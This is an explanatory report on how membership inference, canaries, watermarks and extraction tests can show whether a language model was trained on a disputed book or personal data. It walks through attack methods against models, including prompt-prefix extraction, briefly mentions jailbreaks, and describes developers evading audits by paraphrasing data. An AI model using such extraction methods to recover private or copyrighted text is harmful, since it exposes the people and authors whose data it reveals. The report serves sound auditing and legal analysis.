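# Interpretability methods as evidence of training data use in copyright and privacy disputes

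## What must be proved, and what a trained model stores

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a model as well as its answers. It could provide evidence in court disputes over copyright and personal data. An author may believe that a company trained a language model on her novel, or a private person may believe that a chatbot holds information about him. The company has usually not published a list of the data it used, so someone has to supply evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, use the term "training data proof" for a demonstration, meant to convince a third party such as a judge, that a developer trained a model on particular data.

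Demand for such proofs is high. Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) reports that several prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing a recent paper whose headline measurements Cooper considers invalid.

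### Four questions that disputes run together

Copyright and privacy disputes raise the questions of whether the developer included the item in the training set, whether the finished model holds a copy of it, and whether the model's outputs reproduce it. Privacy cases also ask whether the information relates to an identifiable person. If a model produces a long passage word for word from a prompt that did not contain it, the model must hold the passage, and the passage or a near-duplicate must have been in the training data. However, including an item in the training data does not guarantee that the model will store or reproduce it.

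The answers can differ widely for the same book, as they do for Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*. The novel was in Books3, a collection of some 200,000 pirated e-books on which Meta trained its Llama models, so the first answer is yes. To answer the second question, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, took overlapping passages of about 37 words, gave Llama 3.1 70B the words just before each passage, and computed the probability that the model would continue exactly as the book does. They did the same with a novel that Brown published in 2025, after the model's training data ended, and used the highest probability from that novel as a threshold. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* exceeded it, which is evidence that the model stores them. Yet the model would reliably reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000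 attempts per passage. Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* was also in Books3, but only one of its passages exceeded the threshold. A plaintiff suing over that book could be right that Meta trained on it and still have little or no evidence from the model.

A private person's case can look quite different. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT what information it had about him. According to *AI hallucinations* (2025), by noyb, the privacy campaign group that took up his complaint, the answer described him as a convicted murderer of two of his children. The story was false, but it gave the right number and gender of his children and the right home town. The output concerned an identifiable man, although Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, notes that its status as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. It reproduced no known document.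 Nobody could tell from the answer whether OpenAI had trained on any text about him, or whether the weights held the true details or the model guessed them. A chatbot can state a falsehood about someone without that falsehood being stored anywhere, as heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* points out. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT to which it had since added online search. That may well have corrected the output, but it does not show what the model stores.

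### How a language model holds text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next. In Lemley and Cooper's example, "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" after "The dog barked at the". A decoding rule picks one token, the software adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same output, apart from small hardware effects. Most chatbots instead draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so their answers vary.

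The probabilities come from the weights, the numbers set during training (about 70 billion of them in Llama 3.1 70B). An algorithm goes through the training text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. A low loss on a particular text is therefore the most obvious sign that the model was trained on the text, though a text full of clichés will also have a low loss.

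The model turns a prompt into probabilities through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Llama 3.1 70B. Each layer receives a list of several thousand numbers for every token, uses its own weights to transform the list, and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, depend on the text being processed and exist only during processing, while the weights stay the same for every prompt. Anything a model keeps from its training is in the weights, and activations show how those weights process a particular text.

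An engineer can point to the ones and zeros that make up an ordinary document on a disk, but Lemley and Cooper write that even the people who built a language model typically cannot say which weights hold a particular passage. They add that this is an open scientific problem, not a secret the companies are keeping.

### Memorization and extraction

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the most useful definition of memorization for legal purposes. A model has memorized a piece of training data when an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece can be reconstructed from the model "through any means". Extraction is narrower and occurs when a user intentionally gets the model to generate such a copy. Memorization is therefore a property of the model that results from training, while extraction concerns the model's outputs.

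Both terms exclude much that looks like copying. When researchers prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion with the name Ann Graham Lotz, it returned a slightly grainy version of a training photograph of her, which counts as extraction. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's account, a generated picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford does not, because no such picture existed to be memorized. The character is still recognizable, and an image of that kind may raise a separate copyright problem.

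Why should a model hold a passage that nobody can get out of it? The main reason is arithmetic. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … 

Even a model that gives every correct token a probability of 90% will produce a given run of 50 tokens only about once in 200 attempts. In the *Da Vinci Code* measurement, the threshold was a probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens, or a geometric average of 38% per token. No passage of Brown's own prose in the newer novel exceeded it, so a higher score suggests that the model stored the passage. But a user would need some 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage at that threshold even once. Cooper and colleagues calculate that this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.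 For a passage to appear within 100,000 attempts with the same certainty, it needs an average of about 81% per token. On this evidence, passages that average between 38% and 81% are memorized, but a user could not practically extract them.

Extraction can also fail because nobody has tried the right prompt. Developers train chatbots to answer questions rather than continue documents, which suppresses recitation. Cooper notes that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) and further training can bring the text back. A company may also filter outputs before the user sees them. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that the model stores none of the text.

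A successful extraction is much stronger evidence. The step from extraction to storage is not quite uncontroversial in machine learning, although *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) calls it that. In a 2026 paper, Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where the recognizable image appears only after a separate reconstruction step. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate system, since the model under study generates the text itself. Their reply seems right for long passages, but the prompt may have supplied the words of a short one, so researchers commonly ask for at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

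### Who can see what

What a party can prove depends heavily on what it can get at.

| Access | What it allows | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Prompting, and reading whatever passes the filters | Anyone |
| Token probabilities | Computing the model's loss on a chosen text | Anyone, for open-weight models; outsiders get at most a partial view of closed ones |
| Weights | Reading and altering activations, and further training | Anyone, for open-weight models; otherwise the developer |
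| Training corpus | Searching for the item itself | The developer; the public in rare cases |

Researchers call the first two levels black-box access and the third white-box access. An open-weight model, such as Llama, is one whose weights anyone can download. Some developers of closed models report probabilities through their programming interfaces, but usually only for a few likely tokens in text the model is generating. These probabilities are little help to someone who wants to score their own text.

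Before filing a lawsuit, a plaintiff has only the access that the public has. Once the suit is filed, disclosure (discovery, in the United States) can compel the developer to open its records, and the plaintiff's experts may be allowed to search the training corpus under strict confidentiality. The court decides how much access to grant, and access to the corpus does not include access to the weights. A data protection authority in the European Union can demand the information it needs without a lawsuit. Individuals have a right to know what data a company holds about them, but noyb complains that OpenAI does not honour this right.

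A party may have one of these levels of access without another. Anyone can inspect every weight of Llama 3.1, but not the data it was trained on. OLMo 2, a research model, was released with its training corpus, so anyone can look up whether a page was used. When a party has the corpus, searching its text will generally settle whether a work was used in training better than any test of the model, but it will not settle whether the weights hold the work.

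### What a test result is worth

A party without the training corpus has to infer from the model's behaviour whether an item was in it. A membership test scores each item and flags those above a chosen cutoff as members of the training set. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. For an accusation about one particular item, Zhang and colleagues define the false positive rate more strictly, as how often the test would have flagged the item if the developer had trained the same model without it. Outsiders cannot measure this rate by experiment, since they would need the rest of the training data and the money to train the model again.

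Papers often report a single figure instead, the AUROC, which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. This figure can understate or overstate a test's value as legal evidence. A test that picks out a fifth of the members with no false alarms and ranks everything else at random has an AUROC of only 0.6, yet every book it flags is a member. Another test may reach 0.6 by scoring members in general slightly higher, and be useless for judging any single book.

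A claim that a model has memorized a text needs a negative control, which is the same measurement on material that the model cannot have seen in training. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, the economist Tyler Cowen jokingly suggested suing a toothpick company, because anyone who measures a toothpick finely enough can read the day's *Times* in the digits. A toothpick yields every text equally well, and a negative control tests whether a model does too. Cooper and colleagues asked an OLMo 2 model to repeat Wikipedia passages given in the prompt. It repeated 70.1% of those from its training data and 70.6% of newer ones, so repeating on request is not evidence of memorization. They then had a related model continue passages unaided. When they counted matches of only 10 tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages correctly, but the false alarm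 rate was 1.84%, about a quarter as high. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

How low must the false positive rate be? In American and English civil cases the claimant has to show that a fact is more likely than not. (German courts ask for more, namely that the judge be convinced.) Suppose that a developer used 10% of the books that might have been used, and that a test catches 20% of members with a false positive rate of 1%. Of 1,000 candidate books, 100 are members and the test flags 20 of them. It also flags 9 of the 900 others. A flagged book is then a member with probability 20/29, or about 69%, which is enough. If the true false positive rate is 5%, the test wrongly flags 45 books, and the probability drops to 20/65, or about 31%. In general, with a share *b* of candidates used, a true positive rate *t* and a false positive rate *f*,

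P(member | flagged) = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

In this example the claimant needs *f* to be below about 2.2%. A difference of a few percentage points in *f* can therefore decide the case, and Zhang and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot measure *f* directly. The result depends just as much on the share of candidate books that the developer used. If that share is half, a flagged book is a member with probability 80% even at the worse error rate, so a record showing that the company downloaded a large pirate library may help the claimant more than a better test would. Because the test misses 80% of members, its failure to flag a book is only weak evidence that the developer did not use it. With the 1% error rate, the probability that the developer used an unflagged book falls only from 10% to about 8%.

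### Why litigants want to look inside

Evidence from a model's weights is appealing because outputs understate what the model stores, by a factor of more than five in the case of *The Da Vinci Code*, and filters can hide still more. Outputs also lead to disputes about prompts. OpenAI responded to the *Times* by suggesting that the newspaper had instructed the model to regurgitate, or had picked its examples from many attempts. Evidence from the weights would seem to avoid that dispute, since it would concern the model the developer built rather than the plaintiff's prompts. It would also fit Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, under which prompting is only one way to reconstruct a work.

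The attraction is simpler for a person in Holmen's position, who has no way to check whether the model still contains false data about him. ChatGPT has stopped calling him a murderer, but noyb argues that the false data may remain in the model and that hiding it from users does not end OpenAI's duties towards him. More conversations with the chatbot will not help him, because its answers would leave the story out whether OpenAI had removed the data or only blocked it.

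## Testing whether a text was in the training set

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it is trained on, so a low loss is some evidence of membership, but only if the tester knows roughly what the loss would have been without that text in the training data.

### From loss to verdict

The simplest score is the average loss per token. For a text *x* of *T* tokens,

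L(x) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1),

where the sum runs over all *T* tokens. A tester who flags every text with a low L will mostly flag predictable texts. A parking notice might have a loss of 1.2 under a model that never saw it, while an unusual poem has a loss of 3.0 under a model trained on it.

One remedy is to score the text under a reference model as well. This is a second model, as similar as possible to the first, whose training data did not contain the text. The score is then the difference:

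R(x) = L_reference(x) − L(x).

If the reference model's loss is 1.2 on the parking notice and 3.4 on the poem, the notice scores 0 and the poem 0.4, so the poem now looks more likely than the notice to have been in the training set. Researchers call this difference in loss the ratio score because it equals the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' token probabilities.

A tester with no suitable second model can use a compression program such as zlib, which shrinks repetitive text more than varied text. Dividing the loss by the compressed size makes some allowance for how predictable the text is. The Min-K% score instead ignores the easy tokens:

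Min-K%(x) = (1/|S|) × Σ log p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1), summed over the tokens in S,

where S contains the K% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities (K is often 20). Any competent model predicts "of the" well. It is unlikely to predict a character's odd surname unless it has seen the text, so a Min-K% score close to zero suggests membership.

Finally, the tester sets a threshold by scoring texts that were certainly not in the training set and choosing a cutoff that only, say, 1% of them pass. The false positive rate is then 1% for texts like those. Most of the controversy about membership inference concerns whether that rate also holds for the plaintiff's book.

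### How well the tests work on language models

Shokri and colleagues devised the first membership inference attack on deep neural networks in 2016. They trained a classifier to recognize members of the training set from the confidence of the network's answers. Rezaei and Liu reran the attack on an image classifier in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) and got an AUROC of 0.91. But the attack found none of the members when they held the false positive rate to a few hundredths of a percent.

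The likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, did much better than earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. The attacker trains many models on data that includes the item and many on data that does not, and records each model's loss on the item. The score is the probability of the tested model's loss among the first group of models divided by its probability among the second. The method needs dozens or hundreds of extra models, so for years nobody tried it on large language models.

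Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a strong attack, LiRA, on language models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, each on a random half of a pool of web text. When each model read its data once, as is common in large training runs, and had the amount of data that a standard rule recommends for its size, the best AUROC was 0.699. For the largest model, it was only 0.553. The attack did better when these conditions were changed. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUROC reached 0.753 with a smaller dataset than the rule recommends, and 0.797 after ten passes through a dataset of the recommended size. For many items, the verdict could change with the random order in which the model had read its training data. The attack may also be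 less reliable in practice than in experiments. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that far fewer of the flagged items are members when the developer has taken ordinary precautions against overfitting and members are scarce among the candidates.

Outsiders usually have to rely on the scores that take less compute. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. They matched members and non-members in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. The best average AUROC was 0.68, achieved by both a supervised attack and the compression-corrected loss, one of the oldest and simplest scores. Results were much better on a set of school mathematics problems, where the five best attacks that needed no labelled examples averaged 0.97 against the 32-billion-weight model.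 The attacks that worked at all averaged 0.62 on ordinary web pages and 0.50 on academic papers. Novels and newspaper articles are probably more like the web pages than the mathematics problems, so the mathematics result is of little help to most plaintiffs.

### The missing world

A better score would not remove the objection that Zhang and colleagues raise, which concerns their strict version of the false positive rate. To make it precise, they imagine that the developer has collected a dataset D that includes the book *x*, and then tosses a coin to decide whether to delete the book before training. The false positive rate is

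FPR = P(the test flags x | the developer trained the model on D without x).

The probability here is defined for a fixed book, over the models that training without it might have produced. Outsiders cannot produce even one such model, so testers keep the model they have and score other texts known not to be in its training data. They therefore measure a different probability, defined over texts for a single model.

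Zhang and colleagues use an extreme case to show how far the measured false positive rate can be from the true rate for a particular book. Suppose a model trained without the book would, because of randomness in training, give it a loss of 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, while every other unseen text always gets a loss of 1. A tester who flags any text with a loss below 0.5 as training data, and checks the method on the other unseen texts, will measure a false positive rate of zero, even though the true rate for this book is one half.

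A court could in theory order the developer to retrain the model without the book. But a court with that power could also order the developer to disclose the training corpus, which would make the test unnecessary. The test matters most when the corpus is unavailable, but nobody can calibrate it properly without the corpus.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) examines how much it matters in practice to lack a comparison model trained without the disputed text. The study used OLMo 2 1B, a small open model for which the Allen Institute for AI had published the training data and its order. The researchers repeated the final 50 billion tokens of training before the model's chatbot training, but replaced a small part of the data with their own documents. They had sorted these documents into 7,814 pairs matched in source, length and difficulty,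 and they included one document from each pair, chosen at random. The original model, which was trained on the same data apart from the replacements, served as the reference.

Their main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, one of which it then read once. Reading a document lowered its loss by an average of 0.0221 per token relative to its partner, which amounts to raising the probability of a typical token by about 2%. The effect went in the right direction in 85.4% of the pairs, so a single reading does leave a trace. It seldom identifies a document, however. With the near-perfect reference model, the ratio score had an AUROC of 0.767 and caught 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. If the developer used a tenth of the candidate documents, a flagged one would be a member with probability

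0.1 × 0.038 / (0.1 × 0.038 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 30%,

which falls well short of "more likely than not". With no reference model at all, the plain loss had an AUROC of 0.519 and Min-K% 0.527.

The study also suggests that bad luck in training, the subject of the extreme case above, is a minor problem for a model like this one. Two training runs that differed only in the order of the data gave unseen texts nearly the same losses, with a standard deviation of 0.0075 per token. Related training data had a much larger effect. Most of the inserted text came from papers on arXiv, a scientific preprint site, and the loss also fell on arXiv papers that the researchers had left out, by 0.0421 per token. Training on a given paper lowered its loss by only a further 0.0232. Comparing the models with and without the inserted text on a single paper, without similar unseen papers as a control, would therefore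 mostly measure the effect of other arXiv text. The same may well be true of a crime novel and a model trained on many other crime novels.

Some texts are much easier to detect than others. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of document, they caught 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of arXiv papers. Repetition helped greatly. The test caught 6% of papers that the model had read once, 14% of those it had read twice, 41% at four readings and 79% at eight, although the figures for repeated readings rest on only about 100 pairs each. A much-copied article is therefore a better candidate than an obscure one. Training the model to be a chatbot did not erase the trace, since 89% of the average effect survived it. (The researchers did not try attacks that use the model's activations.)

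### Dates and wording

Many papers had reported better results than these, largely because of how they chose their non-members. Researchers who don't know a model's training data can treat Wikipedia pages from before the model's training as likely members and newer pages as certain non-members. The two groups then differ in date as well as membership. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested eight published datasets of this general kind with blind baselines, which are classifiers that use only the text and not the model. The blind baselines beat the best published attack on all eight.

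On WikiMIA, a widely used set of Wikipedia pages, the best attack had found 43.2% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%. A rule that only looked for dates after 2022 found 52.3%, and a classifier that used only the words on the page found 94.7%. BookMIA is closer to a copyright dispute. Its members are passages from pirated books that GPT-3 had memorized, and its non-members come from books published in 2023 or later. The best attack on GPT-3 had an AUROC of 0.880, while the word classifier reached 0.914 without using GPT-3. When Das and colleagues ensured that the classifier's training and test examples had no authors in common, its AUROC was still 0.803.

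Narrowing the gap between the dates reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Another team compared arXiv papers from February and March 2023. Terms such as "GPT-4" were about 25 times as common in the March papers, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in the middle of that month. A narrow gap also restricts the test to texts published just before the model's cutoff date. Zhang and colleagues point out that the developer may have collected the source long before then, in which case none of the tested texts would be in the training set, even though older texts from the same source were.

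An attack that loses to a blind baseline may still detect membership, but the dataset cannot be used to separate that from detecting age and style. Researchers can build better tests with models whose training data is public. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tests a checkpoint of the open model Pythia from late in its first pass through the data. It draws members at random from the text already used in training, and non-members from the text not yet used. Blind classifiers find no difference between the two groups, and the standard attacks have only limited success. Poor matching can also hide a real signal. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching their members to their non-members, the AUROC of one attack changed by as much as 0.42. On one collection of web pages about mathematics, the AUROC rose by 0.29 for the plain loss and fell by 0.31 for the compression-corrected loss.

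An expert who presents a membership score in court should also present a blind baseline on the same texts. If a word count can distinguish the plaintiff's articles from the comparison articles, a difference in the model's loss is weak evidence that the model was trained on the plaintiff's articles.

### Near neighbors

A test can also give a false positive because the model was trained on similar text. Rezaei and Liu studied this problem in image classifiers and framed it as a trial. An auditor shows the judge images that an attack has flagged, along with evidence that the attack is rarely wrong. The accused company then looks for images that the model cannot have been trained on but represents internally in a similar way, and asks the auditor to test those.

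The attacks frequently flagged these neighbors too. One attack had a false positive rate of 0.003% on the auditor's own data and about 5.5% on the neighbors, some 1,800 times higher. For the likelihood-ratio attack on the same classifier, the rate rose from 0.034% to about 1.1%. Rezaei and Liu conclude that such attacks can show that a model was trained on images of a certain narrow kind, but cannot reliably show which ones. They compare this to firearms examiners, whose error rate in matching bullets to guns rose from 0.02% to 1.5% when studies stopped guaranteeing that the right gun was among the options.

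The sizes of these increases do not carry over to language models, because the classifiers were small and badly overfitted (the one in this example was right about 97% of its training images and 58% of new ones), whereas a language model may be trained on most of its texts only once. The underlying problem is, if anything, worse for text, because people quote, syndicate and paraphrase so much of it. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text outside the training data may still overlap substantially with it, while a lightly edited copy of a training text no longer matches any training string. If a model was trained on ten blogs that quote a news article at length, a test may flag the article even though the developer never collected it from the newspaper. That result is a false alarm if the plaintiff has to prove copying of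 the article itself, but not if proving copying of its words is enough.

### A developer with something to hide

The experiments described so far assume a developer who trained on texts as they were. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, drop this assumption. Their judge-prosecutor-accused protocol has a prosecutor who supplies a text and can query the model, an accused developer who may have reworded the training data beforehand, and a judge who cannot see that data. The judge has to fix a threshold and decide. For a score A to be usable in this setting, they require that it barely changes when a text *x* is replaced by a version *x′* with the same meaning:

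|A(x) − A(x′)| < ε,

for some small tolerance ε. If the original score is further than ε from the threshold, rewording then cannot reverse the verdict.

The researchers checked nine tests against this requirement, including a blind baseline that stayed near chance throughout, as it should with well-matched data. They further trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on texts from five sources, with three passes over each text. They then did the same with machine-made paraphrases and tested each model on the original texts. The table gives the range across the five sources for a popular, low-compute training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

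| Further training on | Average AUROC of the eight tests that query the model | AUROC of the ratio test | Members the ratio test caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 0.66–0.69 | 0.84–0.92 | 12–20% |
| Paraphrases | 0.56–0.60 | 0.67–0.75 | 3–8% |
| Paraphrases with factual details removed | 0.52–0.55 | 0.57–0.63 | 1–6% |

Only the ratio test worked well before paraphrasing, and paraphrasing removed more than half of its detections. The signal persisted more when the researchers adjusted all of the model's weights, with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.8 after paraphrasing. Ertan and colleagues still argue that a judge could not set a reliable threshold when rewording shifts the scores so much.

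They also argue that the models had kept the content. On questions about the texts, models trained on paraphrases scored an average of 52.8 out of 100, compared with 49.5 for models trained on the originals. But the model scored 47.8 before this training, so the scores are weak evidence of what it learned from either version.

The tests arguably gave the right answer. If the developer trained only on a paraphrase, the original wording was not in the training set, and copyright protects wording, not ideas. The developer would still have copied the book to paraphrase it, but that copy would be on the company's disks and perhaps in its records. The experiment is more damaging to a plaintiff who hopes to infer the company's conduct from the model alone than to one who can examine the corpus through disclosure, because the judge in the protocol cannot open the corpus.

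### One canary among a thousand

The best answer to these objections is a test whose false positive rate is known by design. A canary is a random string that an owner hides in a document before publishing it, for example in web page code that readers do not see. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, puts it in an article and keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model appears, the newspaper computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest loss to highest.

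If the developer did not train on the canary, nothing distinguishes it from the other 999 strings except the draw, about which the model contains no information. Each rank is then equally likely, and

P(the canary ranks k-th or better | the developer did not train on it) = k / 1,000.

If the canary ranks first, the p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001. If it ranks seventh, the p-value is 0.007, and if it ranks 300th, the p-value is 0.3, which is too high to support the newspaper's claim. Zhang and colleagues prove the general bound for a canary ranked kth, which is k divided by the number of candidates. The bound holds for any model and any training data. A model may arbitrarily favor certain strings, but the owner's random draw was no more likely to pick one of those than any other. Because the randomness comes from that draw rather than from training, the test doesn't require retraining the model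 without the canary for comparison.

A p-value of 0.001 takes the place of the false positive rate in the earlier formula. It does not mean there is a 0.1% chance that the developer is innocent. If the developer used a tenth of the candidate sources, and the canary in a used source ranks first 20% of the time, then a source whose canary ranks first was used with probability 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0009), or about 96%. The same calculation gave 69% with a false positive rate of 1%.

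The bound depends on conditions that a defendant can challenge. The draw must have been random, so a careful owner would deposit the list and the result with a third party before publication. The canary must be meaningless, so that publishing it does not affect what other people write. The owner must also report every canary tested, because a newspaper that plants separate canaries in 50 articles has a 4.9% chance that at least one of them ranks first among its 1,000 candidates by luck.

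These methods help only owners who planted something before the developer collected the data. A novelist whose book came out in 2015 can write 999 alternatives to one of its sentences today, but the published sentence was not drawn at random from that list. A model may give it a lower loss even if it was not trained on the book, because the sentence is better written than the alternatives or because reviewers quoted it. Adding a canary now would only help her test whether later models were trained on later editions, since existing models were trained without it.

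### Traps and watermarks

A test with a low false positive rate can still miss text that was in the training set. A model trained on a random string only once among trillions of tokens may retain too little of it to affect the string's rank. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) measured this by inserting made-up sequences, called traps, into books and training a model with 1.3 billion weights from scratch. Long sequences repeated a great many times gave an AUROC of 0.75. The study did not use the ranking test, and Zhang and colleagues note that it did not bound the false positive rate. However, traps and the ranking test are easy to combine.

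Developers routinely delete duplicate passages from their data, which can remove traps that rely on repetition. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes traps that vary slightly from one copy to the next. It finds that even aggressive removal of exact duplicates would miss these traps and that a model would still memorize them. It acknowledges that a determined developer could target traps specifically. Quality filters may also discard traps because they look odd. A trap that never reaches the training set cannot lead to a false accusation, but it leaves the owner with no evidence even if the developer used the rest of the book.

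A watermark spreads the signal over the whole text. Software uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and favors green tokens when it generates or rewrites the text. Anyone with the key can then count the green tokens. In an example that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, ordinary writing would contain about 9 green tokens and the watermarked passage contains 28, a count that would occur by chance less than once in a trillion times. That figure is for the passage itself, and the trace in a model trained on such passages is fainter. Zhang and colleagues report that tests can still detect this trace with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked.

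Watermarks suit companies that publish machine-written text better than they suit novelists, who would have to let software choose some of their words. Ertan and colleagues add that repeated paraphrasing can remove a watermark, so a developer could defeat this method too by rewriting the data.

### Pooling many documents

A publisher with thousands of articles may be able to show that a model was trained on its collection without proving that any single article was used. Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, combines weak evidence from the whole collection. The publisher computes several membership scores for each published document and for comparable documents that the developer cannot have had, then tests whether the two groups' scores differ.

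Pooling works well when the comparison is fair. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the score that caught 3.8% of single documents detected training on a collection 80% of the time with only 13 matched pairs, at a false positive rate of 5%. An outsider using the same model's published checkpoint from before the final training stage as a reference would need 87 pairs, which a newspaper could still supply.

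The comparison is rarely fair outside an experiment, though, because real publishers don't choose at random which articles to publish. Maini and colleagues suggested using unpublished drafts as the comparison group. Zhang and colleagues object that a final version is usually more polished than a draft, and that publishing a text changes what other text a model is trained on. In their example, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random and could equally well have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that was never trained on her books would still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter", because its training data would include the reviews, fan fiction and Wikipedia pages. Testing more documents does not fix an unfair comparison. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which were in the model's training data, the test wrongly identified the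 papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

Some collections already contain random strings that can serve as canaries. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026), Rossi, Marek and colleagues point out that code repositories and technical forums are full of them, such as shortened web addresses and the long codes that programs compute to identify files. Anyone who knows how a program makes such strings can later make more of them to compare fairly with the real ones. The researchers took 100 real strings from each collection, made 127 matching new ones for each string, and tested whether the real ones ranked better than chance would predict. The p-value was 0.0031 or lower in all 31 tests on collections that a model had been trained on, and 0.066 or higher in seven tests on other collections.

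This exception to the rule that owners must plant something in advance is important but narrow. It does not cover a novel or a family photograph, which contain no strings of the kind this test needs. Seven tests are too few to confirm a 1% error rate, so the guarantee depends on generating the new strings correctly. Rossi and colleagues found that even using the wrong letter case produced false alarms. If other sites have copied a string, the test shows only that the model was trained on some copy of it.

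The order of a collection can serve the same purpose. Suppose someone publishes a set of exam questions in an arbitrary order. If a model was not trained on the file, the published order is no more likely than any other to have the lowest loss. A tester can therefore shuffle the questions 999 times and compare the model's loss on each version with its loss on the published one. If the published order has the lowest loss of all 1,000, the p-value is again 0.001. Oren and colleagues introduced such a test in 2024 to find out whether models had trained on the questions later used to test them. Like the accidental canaries, it requires no preparation, but it fails for any collection whose order carries meaning, such as the chapters of a novel, because a good model would have a lower loss on the meaningful order even without having trained on it.

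According to Zhang and colleagues, the only sound way to prove from the model itself that it was trained on an ordinary book with no canary in it is to make it reproduce a long passage.

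## Extracting the text from the model

An outsider who gets a model to reproduce a long passage has stronger evidence than any membership score provides, but some matching text proves nothing. A litigant therefore needs to know how the tester chose the prompts, how long the matches were, and what results the same test gives on books the model was not trained on.

### From one prompt to a probability

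The standard procedure requires a copy of the work. The tester takes 100 consecutive tokens from it, gives the model the first 50 (the prefix) and lets it continue. If greedy decoding produces the next 50 tokens (the suffix) exactly as they appear in the original, the tester counts the passage as extracted.

The usual minimum of 50 tokens guards against coincidental matches. If a model gives each token of a stock phrase a probability of 60%, it will produce five such tokens in a row about once in 13 attempts, but 50 in a row only about once in 120 billion. Prose rarely stays that predictable for long, so researchers accept an exact match of 50 tokens as good evidence of memorization and discount much shorter ones. The minimum is a rule of thumb, because a copyright notice or a famous speech can run well past 50 tokens, and a model can learn them from many sources other than the book in question.

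Greedy decoding shows only whether the model reproduces the suffix exactly, and the test fails if even one token is not the model's first choice. Most chatbots sample tokens at random, so it is more useful to know how often the suffix would appear. The probability of the whole suffix, p, is the product of its token probabilities.

Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

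P(at least one success in *n* attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.98, the probability of producing the whole passage in one attempt is p = 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. The probability that it appears at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.64¹⁰, or about 0.99. If the tokens average 0.87, p is only about 0.001. The probability of seeing the passage at least once is then about 1% in ten attempts and 63% in 1,000, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 attempts.

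With an open-weight model, a tester can calculate the probability that the model will produce a passage without running those 3,000 attempts. The tester feeds in the real passage once, reads the probability the model gave each correct token, and multiplies those probabilities together. With a closed chatbot, the tester usually has to prompt repeatedly and compare the answers with the book.

### Two hundred books and fourteen models

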